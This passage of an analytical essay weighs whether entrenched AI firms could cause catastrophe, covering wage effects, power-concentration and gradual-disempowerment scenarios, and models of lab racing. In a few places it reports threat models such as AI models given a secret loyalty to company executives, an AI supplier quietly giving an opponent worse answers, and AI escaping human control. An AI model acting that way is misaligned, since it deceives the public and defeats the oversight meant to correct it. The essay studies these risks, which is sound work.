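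Suppose the archives of 1,000 local newspapers are worth $10 million a year to an AI lab, but losing any one of them would cost the lab only $100, because the others cover most of the same events. If bargaining splits the gain equally between the two sides, a newspaper that bargains alone gets $50. If all 1,000 bargain together, they get $5 million, or $5,000 each.

Competition law may be an obstacle, since independent sellers who agree on terms can look like a cartel. Vincent and colleagues want governments to clarify that such joint ventures are lawful and, if necessary, create an exemption. The AI labs made a similar request when they asked for permission to coordinate a slowdown. A data exemption, like one for the labs, could be too broad.

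Vincent and colleagues think ordinary regulation won't be enough because AI companies have too much political influence. They also doubt that open models would spread power as long as closed models perform better or profiting from open ones takes a lot of capital. But their proposal could help the largest labs if every lab paid the same price, since a large lab could spread the cost over more users. A fee based on revenue would avoid this. Labs can also improve models through reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check, so a data boycott is less threatening than it would have been in 2023.

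### Telling dominance from automation

The employment figures do not suggest that workers in general have become easy to replace. US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, although payrolls fell by 6,000, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs from May 2023 through October 2026 that companies attributed to AI. That is about 5,000 a month, compared with the more than 1.5 million people US employers normally lay off each month.

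But these figures could miss a large loss of bargaining power. The worker whose pay fell from 70 to 50 kept her job, so layoff counts would not include her. Companies may also blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, or avoid mentioning AI when it did lead to cuts. Pay data are more informative, especially when researchers can compare similar jobs in places with different numbers of employers.

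Suppose they found these changes in pay after firms adopted AI, adjusted for inflation:

| | Many local employers | One dominant employer |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs that AI can do | −6% | −9% |
| Jobs that AI can't do | 0% | −1% |

Automation would explain the 6% pay loss where there are many employers, and dominance would explain the 1% loss in jobs that AI can't do. Together they would explain 7 points of the 9% loss among workers who have dominant employers and jobs that AI can do. The other 2 points would suggest that dominant employers use AI to push pay down further than competitive ones do. If the loss were 6% both where there are many employers and where a few dominate, there would be little reason to blame dominance.

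Testing Athey and Scott Morton's theory would require a different comparison, because in their model the seller of AI has the market power. Researchers could look for a merger between AI suppliers that raised prices without improving the technology, and see whether firms that depended on those suppliers raised their own prices without rehiring anyone. For changes in labour law, researchers could compare whether firms with a lot of market power bring cases like the nursing home's, and win them, more often than competitive firms with as many employees.

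## Whether entrenched AI firms are a path to catastrophe

Dominant AI firms could hold down wages, overcharge customers and outlast their regulators without causing a catastrophe. Some researchers still fear that concentrated control of AI could end in mass death or permanent dictatorship. Many steps separate a very profitable company from such an outcome, and most of the disagreement is about whether those steps would happen.

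### What would count as a catastrophe

Four questions help test any claim that a dominant AI firm could lead to disaster. How many people would the disaster hurt, and how badly? Could later generations undo the harm? Has anyone explained every step from the firm's dominance to the disaster? Would the disaster be less likely if no firm were dominant?

The East India Company's rule shows that a catastrophe can be large without being existential. Millions of people, perhaps as many as 10 million, died in the Bengal famine under the company's rule, but it later lost its power and humanity's future remained open. A catastrophe is existential only if it permanently destroys or cripples that future. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three ways this could happen: extinction, a collapse of civilisation without recovery, and permanent disempowerment, in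 which people survive, perhaps in comfort, but lose for good any real influence over where civilisation goes.

Sienicki and Sienicki also insist that each step toward such an outcome needs its own evidence. If a story has five steps and each has a 50% chance of following from the one before, the whole story has about a 3% chance of happening. It may feel much more likely, because a detailed story is easier to imagine than a vague one.

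The effect of dominance is easy to overstate too. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 8% in a competitive market and 10% in a market that a few firms control. Dominance then adds 2 percentage points, so attributing the whole 10% to it overstates its effect fivefold.

People who connect dominant AI firms with catastrophe may be making any of three claims:

- Entrenchment would be a catastrophe in itself, because a few people would hold all the power that matters.
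- Entrenchment would cause a catastrophe later, for example by letting a company or a politician seize a government.
- Entrenchment would weaken society's defences against catastrophes that have other causes, such as an engineered pandemic or an AI system that escapes human control.

### A merger of companies and the state

*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes three processes, called "amplifiers", that could make AI a disaster for most people even if nobody loses control of the technology. It treats this disaster as a tail risk, meaning an unlikely outcome that is bad enough to plan for.

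Carvalho's account of economic concentration starts with a government that fears falling behind China and needs growth to pay for pensions and healthcare. It exempts AI companies from rules on land, energy, copyright and data. Then it helps to pay for their data centres, favours the few companies most likely to build the best models, and protects them from spies. With the state behind them, these companies can raise money more cheaply than anyone else, so they buy up chipmakers, energy suppliers and businesses that use AI, creating what he calls an "AI black hole". Some owners are glad to sell, because a business earns more inside the exempt zone than outside it.

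The AI companies could also take profits from businesses they don't own. Suppose an accounting firm replaces 80 employees with AI, which saves $8 million a year in wages and costs $2 million. Once the employees have left and the firm has rebuilt its systems around one supplier, that supplier can raise its price to $8 million or more before the firm would want to rehire anyone. The supplier can do this only if no competitor offers a similar model for less.

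Economic power then becomes political power. A company that supplies much of a country's mental work could threaten to withdraw it, which Carvalho compares to a national strike. It could also quietly give an opponent worse answers than everyone else, and the opponent would struggle to prove it. In this scenario, AI companies end up sharing control with the security services of the United States or China.

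Carvalho says this process depends on how well the leading companies are protected from competition. If anyone can build good AI cheaply, a country that one company cuts off can turn to another model. He thought the release of DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025 had made this much more likely, and the number of companies competing at the frontier in late 2026 supports his view. But he also says the protection might return if the most advanced AI needs enormous computing power to run, even if it is cheap to train, or if a government restricts who can develop it in the name of security.

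Events in 2026 fit only part of this account. The US government became much more involved with AI companies, but it punished a leading one, Anthropic, by banning it from federal contracts, and it used several suppliers instead of merging with one.

### Elites that no longer need workers

The other two amplifiers do not require protection from competition. One concerns democracy. European elites gave workers votes, schools and pensions partly because they needed workers' labour and feared revolution. If AI and robots did both the work and the policing, their owners would have less reason to share power or wealth.

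Carvalho imagines a family that owns a car factory. Today it hires workers, sells cars and pays several kinds of tax. With good enough technology, the family could use the factory to make robots that grow its food, build its houses and teach its children. Since it would sell nothing and employ nobody, the government would find little to tax. In the extreme version of this future, a small elite lives in luxury and lets everyone else die.

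The loss of bargaining power is more plausible than mass death. An elite that needs nothing from other people also gives up very little by supporting them. If feeding and housing everyone could take just 1% of what robots produced, even a mildly generous elite might do it. But people would still depend on the elite's generosity and have no way to compel its support.

The remaining amplifier is a collapse in human skills. Suppose a new model programs better than 85% of the people who compete in coding contests, when the previous one beat only half. A teenager who sees this may decide not to learn programming. If enough teenagers do the same, the next generation has fewer good programmers, and the model beats 95% of them without having improved. Employers then automate more of the work, which discourages still more students. People also learn from colleagues and parents, so even those who still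 choose to learn could end up less skilled.

The evidence that AI could erode human skills is mostly analogy. Carvalho compares this loss to the decline in literacy after the Western Roman Empire fell and to Indigenous societies' loss of traditional skills under colonial rule. He also reports a counterexample from the board game Go, where people studied a computer's moves and changed how they play after it beat the world's best players.

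Both of these processes leave a small group of owners and political leaders in control. Fifty evenly matched AI companies could start them as easily as one dominant company could, so competition law would do little to prevent them.

### Institutions that drift away from people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that humanity could lose control without anyone taking it. The paper claims that economies, cultures and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they need people to function. About 60% of American national income goes to workers, who spend much of it on things they want. Governments need people to pay taxes and run offices, and even a dictator needs soldiers who will follow orders.

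The gradual loss of human influence starts in ordinary companies. A company that lets AI make decisions about suppliers or investments moves faster than one that waits for a human manager, so it wins customers. Its competitors copy it. As people earn less, they buy less, and businesses focus more on what AI systems and their operators need. Governments collect more of their revenue from AI profits and less from wages. Kulveit and colleagues compare such governments to "rentier states", which are funded by oil revenue and can ignore their citizens.

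In a mild version, people are richer than ever but have little influence over what happens. In a severe version, they can't afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them. Either way, AI-run institutions end up in control, even though every AI system may have done exactly what its owner asked.

Competition causes this drift. A company with no rivals could keep slow human managers, so entrenchment might delay the process. But entrenchment could also speed it up if a dominant company used its profits to remove rules that protected human jobs or required human decisions. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to use their money this way, so the net effect of entrenchment could go either way.

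### Harms that pile up

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts "decisive" risks, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent machine, with "accumulative" ones. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller harms weaken society over the years until a shock it could once have survived causes a collapse it can't recover from.

Her example is a scenario set in 2040 in which nobody ends up in control. Fake images and personalised propaganda have ruined public debate, hackers use household devices to attack power grids, surveillance is everywhere, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. None of these would end civilisation alone, but a country that has lost half its tax base and its people's trust in government will cope badly with an epidemic.

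*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) develops a similar idea, that AI will cause several kinds of harm, that these harms will make one another much worse, and that together they will amount to an existential catastrophe. For instance, a cyberattack on a water supply and a disinformation campaign might each do 10 units of damage alone, but 50 together if people no longer believe official warnings about the water.

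Bales counts the growing concentration of wealth and power among the harms, but assumes that no single actor comes to dominate the world. In his scenario, power stays divided among many governments and companies, and they fail to cope. He aims only to show that this is plausible enough to investigate, and he deliberately leaves out most ways AI might help. His argument therefore gives good reason to look for dangerous combinations of harms, but it is a poor basis for estimating how likely they are.

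### Control by a handful of people

*Extreme power concentration*, published by 80,000 Hours, gives the most detailed account of how a leading AI company could gain permanent control. The non-profit, which advises people on how to use their careers to do good, ranks extreme power concentration among the world's most pressing problems.

In its fictional example, a company called Apex automates AI research in 2029 and pulls ahead of its rivals. The US government, worried about China, puts all American AI development under a secret council, on which Apex gets three of the nine seats. By 2032, AI companies generate most federal tax revenue. When the president proposes blocking a merger between Apex and another big AI company, economic models produced by the council's Apex-built systems predict disaster, and the proposal fails. By 2035, the executives of the two companies can steer nearly every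 important decision without having staged a coup.

80,000 Hours also describes quicker routes. An official might control military robots that engineers had trained to obey him instead of the law. A company might build models with a secret loyalty to its executives and sell them to the army. Or one company might become richer than everyone else combined.

Becoming that rich would take a company more than a decade, even with very fast growth. No company today earns even 1% of the world's income. Suppose one did, and its income grew by 50% a year while everyone else's grew by 5%. It would overtake the rest of the world combined after about 13 years and have 99% of all income after about 26. If its income grew by 15% a year instead, overtaking everyone else would take about 50 years. It would have to hold off imitators and governments throughout.

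In this scenario, a few people in a company or a government would end up in control, and the case that they could keep it permanently is stronger than in the other scenarios. Strikes wouldn't hurt a ruler who doesn't need workers, and an uprising would have little chance against an automated army. AI systems could go on enforcing a ruler's wishes after the ruler's death. If one group controlled the whole world, no foreign enemy would be left to defeat it.

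The scenarios differ a lot in how much they depend on dominant AI firms:

| Scenario | Who ends up in control | Does it need entrenched AI firms? |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies merge with the state | Companies and security services | Yes |
| Elites no longer need workers | Owners and political leaders | No |
| Human skills collapse | Owners and political leaders | No |
| Institutions drift away from people | AI-run institutions | No, competition drives it |
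| Harms build up until society collapses | Nobody | No |
| A polycrisis | Many governments and companies | No |
| A few people take over | Company executives or officials | Usually, since one group needs a large lead |

### Whether people would resist in time

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises the gradual scenarios for describing a society that moves towards disaster without serious resistance. He argues that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group include only feedback that makes the danger worse. In earlier periods of technological change, people organised, rebelled and rewrote laws. They also reacted to what they expected to happen. A rumour that a bank will fail can make it fail, because customers rush to withdraw their money. Similarly, fear of mass unemployment could start a political revolt years before the jobs disappear.

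Recent American politics supports him, since the Senate almost unanimously removed a proposed ban on state AI laws that several big companies had wanted. But his criticism is slightly too strong. Kasirzadeh draws the path to collapse as a zigzag to allow for temporary recoveries. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether governments and public opinion would correct the economy, and explain why they might fail to. If the state taxed AI companies and gave everyone an income, people would depend less on companies but more on the state, which would no longer need taxes from ordinary people.

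Resistance could also make matters worse. Jedlička expects conflict to change the course of history in unexpected ways, and some of those could be violent. His argument is a reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth, but it doesn't show that the outcome would be good.

Sienicki and Sienicki raise a different objection to stories of gradual decline. They argue that handing decisions to machines isn't permanent disempowerment, because people may keep the right to overrule the machines, the ability to replace them and institutions that can change the arrangement. The same reasoning applies to dominant firms. A country that buys all its AI from one company is in a weak position, but it has lost control only if it can no longer regulate, replace or take over the company.

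So a lot depends on whether people act while they still can. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI firms receive 10% of a country's income and that their share grows by 30% a year, which is a loop gain of 1.3. After a delay, the public notices and the legislature passes rules that would cut this growth by 40 percentage points if officials enforced them fully. But the firms can block part of the enforcement, and the part they can block equals their share of income. Once the rules are in force,

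yearly growth = 30% − 40% × (1 − the firms' share)

The rules exactly cancel the growth when the firms' share of income is 25%, because 40% × 0.75 = 30%. Without rules, the firms would have 22% of income after three years and 29% after four. Rules that start after three years therefore shrink the firms' share, but rules that start after four only slow its growth. If the public needs 18 months to notice the problem and the legislature takes another two and a half years, the rules start after four years, too late to shrink the share.

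The deadline changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Assumption | The rules work if the firms' share is below | Latest start |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 25% | 3 years |
| The firms' share grows by 15% a year | 62.5% | 13 years |
| The rules cut growth by 60 points | 50% | 6 years |
| The firms can block half as much | 50% | 6 years |
| The firms always block a fifth of enforcement | Any level | No deadline |

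The deadline exists only because the firms get better at blocking rules as they get richer. If they could never block more than a fifth, the rules would work no matter when they started, since 40% × 0.8 = 32%. Anyone who warns that it will soon be too late to act is therefore making a strong assumption about political influence.

The evidence for that assumption is mixed. Mergers lead firms to lobby more, but lobbying grows more slowly than revenue, and in Callander and colleagues' model, political protection may end once a firm is far ahead. AI firms have also spent money on opposite sides in elections, so they don't act as one bloc. But mass unemployment, the event most likely to alarm the public, would also take away many people's power to strike. A delay of a few years could then do much more harm than it did when workers organised against the railways and steel companies.

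### Whether fewer labs would be safer

Some people think concentration would make AI safer, because a lab with no competitors has no reason to rush and a regulator can watch one company more closely than ten. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race leaves less time to learn how to control advanced AI, draws money and people away from safety research, and encourages secrecy.

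*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) models how the risk of catastrophe could depend on the number of labs. The model covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to use to make its AI more capable. Using more improves the lab's chance of winning a large commercial prize but raises the risk of a catastrophe that would ruin every lab. Safety knowledge builds up over time, so in the main case delay makes the whole period less dangerous.

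A lab will accept another month's delay only if the delay reduces the total hazard by at least

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

Here N is the number of labs and r is the monthly discount rate, which measures how much a lab dislikes waiting. κ measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. With three labs, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the threshold is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%. If all the labs had to follow one rule, they would accept the delay for a reduction of only 0.25%, because none could get ahead by refusing.

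| | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three labs under a common rule | 69 months | 6% |
| Two labs racing | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five labs racing | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs racing, with a head start worth half as much | 29 months | 49% |

By the same formula, a single lab would go as slowly as labs under the common rule. This is a serious argument for concentration. But the percentages are not forecasts, because Gan took the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and chose κ so that three labs would race at the assumed speed. The model is useful for comparing market structures, though the comparison also depends on its assumptions. For example, Gan assumes that there is no danger after the period ends, so he doesn't count anything the winner might do with its power.

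The results in the table are also an argument against entrenchment. A head start is worth less when customers can easily switch to a better model that comes out later, and halving its value makes a race among three labs slightly safer than the original race between two. If labs expected the winner to keep the market for decades, the prize would be larger and they would race harder. Raising π from 0.5 to 0.75 lifts the threshold from 8.3% to 12%. 80,000 Hours similarly argues that a world with one AI company might be calmer, but that the struggle to become that company could be extremely dangerous.

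In Gan's model, a common rule would slow labs down just as a monopoly does. Immediate publication of every discovery would too, because no lab could then get ahead, but in practice publication would be delayed and would also help foreign competitors. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can adjust their speed at any moment, and suggests that rivals may sometimes hold back on their own. They are more likely to do so when the danger is greater, safety research advances faster and they care more about the future. In those conditions, labs would have less need for an antitrust waiver to slow down.

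Having fewer labs doesn't guarantee closer supervision either. A regulator with 60 inspectors could assign 20 to each of three labs but only six to each of ten. But a government that depends on one lab may be afraid to act on what its inspectors find. The Pentagon was able to punish Anthropic because it had other suppliers.

Competition can also limit the damage from a dangerous fault in one company's model, because customers can switch to another company and rivals have a strong incentive to publicise the fault. Gan's model leaves out this benefit because, in the model, a catastrophe at one lab destroys the value of every lab. Competition therefore helps more against faults that people can discover and survive than against an accident that nobody survives. Concentration in one country would not end a race with another, so an American monopoly might still hurry to stay ahead of China.

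### How 272 experts rated the risk

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks from AI over three rounds in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then change their answers. For each risk, the experts estimated the likelihood of different levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5), over the following five years.

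Power centralisation was among the five most severe risks. The experts put its chance of causing a catastrophe above 10% if companies and governments carried on as usual, and still above 10% if people took practical safety measures. Only four other risks stayed above 10% with those measures. Competition between developers was also in the top five, with a 16.6% chance of catastrophe under business as usual, but it was no longer above 10% when the experts assumed safety measures. They apparently thought competition would be easier to fix than concentrated power.

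These numbers are less alarming than they look, because the definition of a catastrophe was broad. It included a million deaths, but also a financial loss of more than $100 billion (about $12 per person on Earth) and harms that are hard to measure, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy. Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks passed the 10% mark. By comparison, Saeri and colleagues cite a forecasting tournament that put the chance of AI causing human extinction this century at roughly 3%.

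Saeri and colleagues describe the percentages as a summary of what experts believe, not as measured frequencies. Power centralisation can also mean a government using AI to crush its opponents, so the rating doesn't apply only to dominant companies. The survey is good evidence that many specialists take concentrated power seriously, but it provides little evidence about whether they expect market dominance to be the cause.

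### How the three claims hold up

The claim that entrenchment would itself be a catastrophe is convincing only for the most extreme entrenchment. If a few people could make every important decision forever, humanity would be permanently disempowered, even if everyone had a comfortable home. But a company can dominate the market for AI while voters still choose the government and courts still enforce the law. High prices, lower wages and biased rules would hurt a great many people, but societies have reversed all of these before.

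The claim that entrenchment would cause a catastrophe later has a more complete chain of steps, especially in scenarios that end with a few people in control. The early steps have partly happened, since AI is already speeding up AI research and governments depend on a few suppliers. The decisive steps have not happened. No lab has kept a growing lead over its rivals, AI has not replaced most workers, and no company controls an army. Each of these steps might become possible if AI surpasses the best human researchers in 2027, as some forecasters expect, so their absence in 2026 is only limited reassurance. A government could also take most of the same steps without help from a dominant company, so entrenchment adds less to the danger.

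The claim that entrenchment weakens society's defences needs the fewest new assumptions. Firms lobby more after they merge, companies can design products so that regulation hurts voters, and outsiders cannot check some of what AI labs report about their own research. The resulting increase in risk could still be small. Suppose a safety rule would cut the chance of a catastrophic accident from 4% to 2%, and a competitive industry couldn't block the rule. If dominant firms had a one in four chance of blocking it, the chance of an accident would be 0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 4% = 2.5%, half a percentage point higher than with a competitive industry.

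It is uncertain whether concentration raises or lowers the risk. If having fewer firms also reduced racing enough to cut the risk by a quarter, the 2.5% would fall to about 1.9%, slightly below the 2% in the competitive industry. Someone who mainly fears reckless racing and someone who fears weak regulation could therefore agree on the facts about market power but disagree about whether to break up the leading labs.

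### Observations that should change minds

Some of these disagreements should narrow as more evidence arrives. A fair reader should become more worried about a catastrophe caused by entrenched firms if:

- one lab's lead over its closest rival grew from months to more than a year, particularly if it kept its best models for itself
- a government exempted favoured AI companies from ordinary laws and restricted who else could develop AI
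- AI companies paid most of a country's taxes while the share of income going to workers fell steeply
- an army came to rely on AI systems that one company or one official could redirect without anyone else's consent
- courts or legislatures ruled against a dominant AI company and then found that they couldn't enforce the decision

The risk would look smaller if rivals kept catching up even after AI took over most AI research, if large customers could change suppliers within weeks, and if unions and voters kept winning disputes about automation. Successful public control of one very powerful company would be especially informative, because most frightening scenarios assume that such control eventually fails.

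To inform the dispute about racing, researchers could check whether labs test their models for less time when a close rival is about to release one. If labs cut testing short only when a rival was close behind, the case for fewer labs, or for a common rule, would be stronger. If a lab with a comfortable lead tested no more carefully than the others, there would be little reason to expect a monopolist to be cautious.
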